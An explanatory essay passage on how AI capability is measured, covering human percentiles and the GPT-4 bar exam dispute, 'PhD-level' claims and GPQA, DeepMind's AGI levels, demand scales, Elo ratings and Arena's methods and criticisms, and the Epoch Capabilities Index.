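Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double overall progress. Greenblatt's formula implies a factor of 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses around 5 and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at around 8. Anthropic has said it would take a factor of about 40, roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which Redwood Research finds very hard to believe. In August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly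 faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A true fourfold gain in researchers' speed would be compatible with that statement if doubling progress takes a factor of 5, but not if it takes 3.5.

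## Comparing machines with human percentiles, school grades and PhDs

One can measure an AI system by where it would rank among people who take the same test, instead of by how many workers it can replace. "Top 10% of test-takers", "high-school level" and "PhD-level" are claims of this kind. Each needs a reference population, the group of people whose scores supply the ranking, but such claims often leave it out.

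### Percentiles and the bar exam

A score's percentile is the percentage of people in the reference population who scored lower. If 620 out of 1,000 people scored below 298, a score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile. In a different group of 1,000 people, the same score could be at the 45th or the 90th percentile.

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in many US states. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put this score at about the 90th percentile and the older GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th.

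Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no explanation of how OpenAI had arrived at the 90th percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure does roughly match an unofficial conversion from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. Martínez ranked the same score against other groups:

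| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. The last row then takes only simple arithmetic. Out of 100 first-time takers, about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and about 62 score below 298. So 31 of the 69 who passed did worse than GPT-4, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, the figure in its tables for a score of 300.)

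The right row depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez favours comparison with first-time takers in general, and with those who passed if the claim is about lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first calculated GPT-4's score rejected his conclusion. METR's time horizons have a similar weakness, since they depend on the skill of the people who set the human baseline.

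The score itself was also less reliable than it looked. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, but the people who graded GPT-4's essays had neither the official rubric nor the training that bar examiners get. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. It was at the 64th percentile of first-time takers when the prompt simply asked GPT-4 to answer the question, and at the 87th when the prompt included sample questions and answers.

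### Unequal steps

Even when everyone agrees on the reference population, percentiles also have the problem that the same gain in marks raises a candidate's percentile more in the middle of the distribution than near the top. In Martínez's estimates for first-time takers, going from 290 to 300 marks lifts a candidate from the 53rd percentile to the 64th, while going from 360 to 370 lifts a candidate from the 98th to the 99th.

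His figures fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 35 marks, which gives the cost of a ten-point rise in percentile:

| Rise in percentile | Extra marks needed |
|---|---|
| 50th to 60th | 9 |
| 80th to 90th | 16 |
| 89th to 99th | 39 |

Measured in percentiles, an AI system that gained the same number of marks every year would seem to improve quickly through the middle of the human range and then hardly at all. GPT-4 scored 85 marks more than GPT-3.5, which took it from about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers to the 62nd. Another 85 marks could add at most the remaining 38 percentile points.

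Percentiles also change quickly when the people in the reference population perform similarly. On a training exam for plastic surgeons, GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 78%, according to *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023). Those scores were at the 3rd and 97th percentiles among 1,255 residents (doctors in specialist training). The exam also has separate norms for each year of training, so one set of answers has several percentiles.

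Percentiles distort the differences between marks, because they depend on how many people score near a given mark. The marks themselves may also be unevenly spaced, as with any test score.

### School grades and mental age

In 1908 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon sorted test questions by the age at which most children could answer them. A child of any age who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had a mental age of twelve. Grade equivalents, which American schools use, work in much the same way. If a fourth-grader gets an "eighth-grade" score on a fourth-grade arithmetic test, the child did as well as a typical eighth-grader would on the same test, but may know no algebra.

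These units aren't evenly spaced either. Children improve much more between six and seven than between sixteen and seventeen, and a mental age of forty means very little. Qualifications are even less precise, because people with the same degree differ widely in what they can do. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) compares chatbots with the educational attainment of American adults, 37% of whom have at least a bachelor's degree.

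A twelve-year-old's score on one test is a decent guide to abilities that the test didn't cover, because children's abilities tend to develop together. A twelve-year-old who reads well can almost certainly count the cups on a table. A language model learned in a very different way, so its score on one test may not be a good guide to its other abilities.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026, shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When they had to answer every repeat and close variant of a question correctly, their average fell to 85.8%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot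 at over 92 percent* that the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Yet AI systems have contributed to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, two of the best-known problems in mathematics.

Models probably fail less often on easy questions in general than on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the remaining errors. Still, a system that can help with research mathematics but sometimes miscounts mugs doesn't fit any school grade.

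### What "PhD-level" means

Claims that a model is "PhD-level" have often rested on GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts with a PhD in the field, or working towards one, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so after correcting for guessing, the outsiders knew the answer to only about one question in eight.

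Model scores usually refer to GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. The experts' 65% is a poor yardstick for this subset, because selecting questions this way guaranteed that the experts who checked them scored 100%. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out.

OpenAI has used comparisons with PhDs to mean different things. In 2024 it had an internal scale of progress whose second level was a system that could solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools. That September it reported that its o1 model had beaten people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of exam questions in three sciences on which they scored about 70%. OpenAI added that this meant o1 was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in every respect. By the launch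 of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was comparing the model to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

Universities award a PhD for a piece of original research that usually takes years, not for any of these. A person who can answer GPQA questions has usually had the training to do such research, so the score is evidence of a person's research ability. Using it as evidence of a model's research ability requires separate evidence that models which can answer the questions can also do the research.

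GPQA Diamond no longer separates the best models. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed the top three scores as between 94.7% and 95.5%, a gap of one or two questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy test.

Its best-known successor, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 graduate-level questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers rejected every question that a leading model could already answer, so these models were bound to score low at first (University of Sydney, 2026). GPT-4o got 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025. By mid-2026 Google's Gemini had reached 45.9%, according to GB News' *Artificial intelligence ready to score full marks*. But even a high score wouldn't be "PhD-level" in the ordinary sense, because the questions range from mathematics to the humanities and nobody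 has a PhD in all those subjects.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. It also added Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out 70 scientific research tasks. Tests like Terminal-Bench-Science, or GDPval's comparisons with working professionals, are closer than exams to the work people expect from someone they hire with a doctorate.

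### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed dividing the way there, and beyond, into levels with a stated reference population. *Position: Levels of AGI* sets them out:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
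| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every person |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system can have a level for one narrow task, or a general level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the researchers considered chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks.

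It isn't always clear who "has the skill". GPT-4's bar exam score rated Expert against February takers, Competent against July takers, and below Competent against people who passed.

The levels are at least more evenly spaced in marks than in percentiles. On Martínez's curve, Competent and Expert are about 45 marks apart and Expert and Exceptional about 37, although the first gap covers 40 percentile points and the second only nine.

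The levels don't help much in predicting performance on new tasks. The researchers deliberately proposed no benchmark and didn't say what proportion of tasks a system must pass. A system can have weak spots and still reach a general level, so a Competent system could be very bad at a particular task. Anyone using the levels has to choose a representative set of tasks and find enough skilled people to attempt each one.

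*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, comes closer to describing a measurement procedure. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. People and AI systems would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, and each system would get a percentile for each faculty. The reference population is now a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses another reference, the "well-educated adult". Good tests are still missing for several faculties, including attention and learning.

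A profile of ten percentiles is more informative than a single level, but it is easy to misread. Only a minority of people are above the median on all ten faculties, so a system with that profile is not equivalent to an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, the proportion would be one person in 1,024. Because they are related, the actual proportion is higher.

### Demand scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start with the questions instead of the people. They rate each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from level 0, where the question makes no such demand, to level 5 and above. (One scale, for the volume of work, follows the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so human task time is only one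 of the 18 demands.)

The levels are meant to follow the logarithm of how few people could succeed:

level = −log(share of people who could succeed)

If the logarithm has base 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten could answer it, level 2 if one in a hundred could, and level 5 if one in 100,000 could. Each step up divides the number of people who could answer by ten, much as each extra "nine" of reliability divides the failure rate by ten. This spreads out the top of the human range, where percentiles bunch together. The reference population is everybody, so nobody has to decide who counts as skilled.

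Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale and had GPT-4o apply it to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, rather than giving the questions to a sample of the world's population. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (an average correlation of 0.86). But people and a model can agree on which questions are harder and still be wrong about how many people could answer them. Romero and colleagues have since proposed calibrating such scales against data from human tests.

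A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability also wouldn't change when new models came out, which is an advantage over ranking models against one another.

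For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict from a question's levels whether the model would get it right. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

| Questions to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 0.84 |
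| From new tasks | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar questions but slightly worse on new tasks, at 0.79. So the scales carry over to unfamiliar tasks, though they work less well there. On new benchmarks, the drop was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Scales++* (2025) uses most of the same scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks that are cheaper to run.

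These results support the order of the levels more than their spacing. The forecasting programs were built from decision trees, which only use whether a level is above or below some cutoff, so doubling the distance between levels 4 and 5 would leave the forecasts essentially unchanged. The claim that each level is an equal step therefore depends on the population definition, which nobody has checked at the high levels.

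### Beyond the best human

A percentile can reach its maximum well before a system matches the best human. GPT-4 got the top grade, 5 out of 5, on an American high-school biology exam, and OpenAI reported this as the 85th percentile because 15% of students also get a 5. No system can rank higher on that exam, even if it is better at biology.

Even on a test without such a ceiling, the size of the human sample limits how high a percentile it can reliably measure. A random sample of 1,000 adults has only about a 10% chance of including anyone from the top one in 10,000, and its best score could be quite different from that of another sample of 1,000. Burnell and colleagues mention this difficulty, and use the 99th percentile rather than the sample's maximum as their example of a very strong profile.

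A logarithmic scale stays useful for longer, but the world's population still limits it. With base 10 and about eight billion people, a task that only one person can do is at level 9.9. A rubric can still describe harder tasks, but someone has to extrapolate their levels because they can no longer depend on how many people succeed. Hard questions run out much sooner. The best models that Zhou and colleagues tested still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so their ability scores above that level come from extending a fitted curve.

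In Google DeepMind's table, the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish are both at the Superhuman level because both play better than every person. Any later version of Stockfish would be at that level too, even if it beat the old version in every game. Finding out how much stronger the new version is requires having the two versions play each other.

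## Elo points and the odds of winning a comparison

Chess organisations turn the results of games into Elo points, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Language models now get ratings on the same scale, based on people's votes between pairs of answers instead of game results.

### The Elo formula

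expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The Elo scale also uses the logistic curve, with each 400 points of rating difference multiplying the odds of winning by ten. For a gap of 100 points, the odds are 10^(100/400), or 1.78 to 1, and the expected score is 1.78 / 2.78, or 64%.

| Rating gap | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
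| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A draw counts as half a win, so an expected score of 64% could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

After each game, both ratings move towards the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player gains about 20 points for beating someone rated 100 points higher and about 12 for beating someone rated 100 points lower. These formulas use only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

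### Bradley–Terry strengths

Elo's formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. It gives each player a strength instead of a rating:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. A player's strength is 10^(Elo rating/400), so every 120 points roughly doubles it.

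Unlike ratings, strengths have a true zero. A player of strength zero loses to everyone with positive strength and would need an Elo rating of minus infinity. Ratios of strengths are also meaningful, because doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent. Odds of 1 to 4 against a strong opponent become 1 to 2, and even odds against an equal become 2 to 1.

A difference in Elo points measures only the odds that one competitor will beat another. A sprinter who always runs 100 metres in 9.9 seconds will win every race against one who always takes 10 seconds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first sprinter is infinitely stronger, though only 1% faster.

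The odds also depend on how much luck the contest allows. If A wins 60% of single games, A is 70 points ahead. In best-of-three matches, A would win about 65% of the time and be 106 points ahead, without having improved. (The same mathematics works when a benchmark question replaces one of the players, or when judges compare an AI system's paid work with a person's.)

### Draws between chess engines

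The best chess engines almost never make a clear mistake, so most games between them from the normal starting position end in a draw. If the stronger of two engines wins 2 games in 100 and draws the rest, it scores 51%, which puts it only 7 Elo points ahead.

Tournament organisers get around this by starting games from unbalanced openings that give one side an advantage. Suppose our stronger engine wins 60% of its games from the better side, loses 20% from the worse side, and draws the rest. It scores 80% from the better side and 40% from the worse, or 60% overall, so its lead is now 70 points.

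The lead has grown tenfold, although the engines are the same. It's hard to say which figure is right. Unbalanced openings test whether an engine can convert an advantage or defend against one, which is surely part of being good at chess. But these engines would rarely reach such positions from a normal start.

The opposite happens when an engine plays people. If the engine wins every game, no finite Elo lead fits its record, because any finite lead predicts an occasional loss. Yet few people would call the engine infinitely better at chess. It wins mostly by avoiding the mistakes that people make.

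### Voting on pairs of answers

The best-known ratings of language models come from Arena, a website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and that later became a company, LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on these scores.

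Arena at first updated ratings after every vote, as in chess. It now fits Bradley–Terry strengths to all the votes together, which suits models because most of them, unlike chess players, don't change between games. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a tie counts as half a win and half a loss for each model. Only differences between ratings matter, so Arena fixes the scale by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114.

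The fit also predicts win rates for pairs that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.78 × 1.5, or 2.67 to 1, so A should beat C 73% of the time.

Leads at the top are usually small. In votes from April to July 2025, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,124 and OpenAI's o3 at 1,079. That 45-point lead means Gemini should win 56% of votes between the two.

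Arena's voters are anonymous, and Arena knows little about them. Just over half of recent prompts were in English, about 26% involved coding and 7% maths, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) think the users lean towards software developers, and mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) illustrates that preferences also differ between prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Different voters could therefore produce different ratings from the same answers.

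Voters like long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley–Terry fit almost as if it were another player. For each vote, it divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, and does the same for headings, bold text and lists. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. The fit then estimates how much of each win to credit to style.

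Length mattered about eight times as much as lists, the next largest factor. With the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The corrected ranking has been the default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

The correction treats length as having no merit of its own. LMSYS admits that this can be wrong, since a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. A model that explains its reasoning well could therefore get too low a score.

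### Preference cycles

In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the third. All three moves get the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts even odds for every pair, even though paper always beats rock.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found a cycle of this kind among three programs that play Go. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using its value network, which judges positions, and the other using its policy network, which suggests moves. The third was Zen, a rival program.

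| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. No other ratings would have done much better. For ratings to fit exactly, the product of the odds around any loop of players must equal 1, and here all three odds are greater than 1.

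Cycles also make a rating depend on which other programs are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding many copies of an opponent that a program beats can inflate the program's rating. If the pool were full of copies of Zen, the policy version would get a high rating and the value version a mediocre one, even though the value version usually beats the policy version.

Elo ratings can mispredict results even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear, but a 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 100 points, and two such gaps add up to 200, which predicts that A beats C only 76% of the time. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a clear order but gaps that don't add up.

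Votes on language models contain cycles too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found more of them in Arena's data than chance would explain. Cycles don't necessarily affect which model ranks first. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that in a selection of models from an early Arena dataset, GPT-4 beat each of the others more often than not, but the models as a whole didn't form a consistent order.

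Xing suggests that voters' limited attention is one cause. An obviously nonsensical answer loses nearly every vote, while a fluent answer with a buried error may get half. Two models that split the vote this way get equal ratings, although the difference between them could matter more than in the first case. This is a serious worry for a unit of capability, because better models' errors are presumably harder to spot.

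### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published an audit of Arena that covered 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. They mainly objected that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

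Choosing the best of many scores inflates a model's rating even if the versions tested are identical. If each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, by chance. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

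The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also points out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap.

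More votes do reduce the effect of luck, as the operators say. But if the versions really differ, the company also gets to pick the one Arena's voters like best, and more votes don't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a good thing because it helps companies find their best models. It is less good for measuring capability, since the version voters like best may not be the most capable.

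Companies can also train on data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. When they trained a small model on different mixtures of data, raising Arena's share from zero to 70% increased its win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show the same gain on Arena itself. That's fair, but the experiment shows that a model can get much better at Arena's kind of prompt without knowing more.

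Another part of the disagreement is mostly about definitions. LMArena disputes Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% for open-source models and says open models make up 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. If models with downloadable weights are included, Singh and colleagues' total is almost 39%.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions of a model privately. If a company releases a model tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models.

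### Whether 50 points in 2023 equals 50 points today

Elo points keep their size along the scale better than the other units do. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to compare models' head-to-head results with those implied by their results against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the two matched almost perfectly.

Related models were the exception. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Those percentages correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 points. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the ratings predicted, though only about 1.2 times when ties were included. So the points are least accurate for comparing a new version with the old one, which is probably the comparison its maker cares about most. Correcting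 for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order.

The Elo gap between two models depends on the kind of task. In November 2025, Arena introduced a leaderboard for expert prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts and separate models more sharply, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. If both models can answer an easy question perfectly, people vote by taste, and the gap shrinks. Unbalanced openings similarly widen the gaps between chess engines.

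Different measurers would probably agree on large gaps between models but not on which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes could change the top model. They chose the two votes for maximum effect, so the result mainly shows how close the leading models were. Arena documents its assumptions more than most leaderboards do, by publishing its code and logging changes to its method.

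Changes of method also make comparisons across years difficult. A 50-point gap predicts that the higher-rated model will get 57% of the votes in any year, but the voters, the prompts and the rules have all changed. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's rating is still based on the prompts people submitted when it was in use.

Voters have become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked at pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among decisive votes in 2024, however, the stronger model's share stayed flat. This is good news for ratings based on comparisons, because people's preferences between the same two models held steady even as their standards rose.

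Ties reduce the stronger model's lead. Suppose it wins 64% of decisive votes, which gives it a lead of 100 points if only those votes count. If "both are bad" votes count as ties, and there are no other ties, the lead would be 84 points at the 2023 share of such votes and 76 at the 2024 share. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats, but only the decisive ones, which pushes the lead back towards 100. The prompts in these battles are also longer and harder, and include more coding.

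Over longer periods, Elo points show progress that a measure of satisfaction would not. Chen and colleagues calculate that an average model in Arena's August 2024 battles would score 78% against an average one from May 2023, a gain of about 220 points in 15 months. Yet at both dates, about a fifth of the votes were "both are bad".

A 50-point gap in 2023 therefore probably corresponds to close to the same split of votes as a 50-point gap today, apart from any effect of changes in the tie rules. There is little reason to think the two gaps represent the same difference in what the models can do. The claim about votes is easy to check. Many models from 2023 have downloadable weights, so Arena could put two of them back into battles on today's prompts and see whether the old gap returns.

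## Index points fitted across many benchmarks

A capability index combines existing benchmark results into a single score per model, whereas Arena can rate a model only after people vote on new answers. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is meant to compare models that are too far apart for any one benchmark, since benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

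Three maths benchmarks in its 2025 data show the problem. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains contest problems, and FrontierMath contains much more advanced mathematics.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | no score | no score |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | no score |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | no score | 7% | 1% |
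| o3 | no score | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | no score | 91% | 27% |

None of the three benchmarks alone is enough to compare Llama 2 with GPT-5. Llama 2 would presumably get close to 0% on the harder two, as would a much worse model, and GPT-5 would get close to 100% on GSM8K. But GPT-4 has scores on the first two and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has scores on the last two, and an index uses overlaps like these to put every model on one scale. GPT-4's 1% on the contest problems shows only that they were far too hard for it, so the index also needs benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

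### The formula

The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is the model's index score. Each benchmark has a difficulty, measured on the same scale, and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how fast scores rise as models improve.

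Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. The last row below applies the same formula to the record score of 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 set in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

| Capability | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
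| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 points better than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. A model must gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

Each index point multiplies the odds of success by about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML, so its effect on the odds depends on the benchmark, unlike that of an Elo point.

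### Fitting everything at once

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch AI has to estimate them all from the scores. If models A and B both take benchmarks X and Y, there are four scores and six unknowns: two capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes.

Two of the six are free choices. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if every capability and difficulty is doubled and every slope is halved. Epoch AI fixed both the position of zero and the size of a point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

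If A and B are those two models, the four scores determine everything else (log-odds are in brackets):

| Benchmark | A, at 130 | B, at 150 | Slope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% (0) | 88% (2) | 0.10 | 130 |
| Y | 12% (−2) | 73% (1) | 0.15 | 143.3 |

On Y, the log-odds rise by 3 over 20 points, so the slope is 3/20 = 0.15. The log-odds reach zero at 2/0.15 = 13.3 points above A, so Y's difficulty is 143.3.

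A third model, C, takes only Y and scores 88%. The log-odds of that score are 2, which places C at 156.7, 13.3 points above Y's difficulty. The formula predicts that C would score 94% on X.

If C then takes X and scores only 88%, that result alone would put it at 150. No set of numbers now fits all six scores exactly, so the fitting program finds the best compromise. It can change C's index score and the slopes and difficulties of both benchmarks, which changes the index scores of any other models that took them. A model's index score can therefore change without anyone retesting it. For example, Epoch AI's figures for o3 have ranged from about 144 to 147.

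The real problem has the same form but is larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It had to estimate 253 numbers, which is 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two values chosen to fix the scale. The paper fixed its scale with a benchmark instead of two models, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale.

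An index point is therefore one twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-5 by 24 points, which is 1.2 times that gap.

### Uncertainty and perfect scores

Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because their scores are set by definition. Every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

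A logistic curve reaches 100% only when a model's capability is infinitely far above the benchmark's difficulty, so Epoch AI replaces any score above 99.9% with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this cutoff.

Judged on ARC-AGI alone, a model that scored 99.9% would be 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scored 99% would be 22 points above it. The new method also assumes that scores are less noisy near 0% and 100%, which gives small differences there more influence. Scores on other benchmarks reduce this effect, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be in the index.

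### One number for many skills

The formula gives each model one capability value for all benchmarks, so it can't represent a model that is good at code and bad at images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found such cases by comparing predicted scores with real ones. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on the image benchmark GeoBench. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

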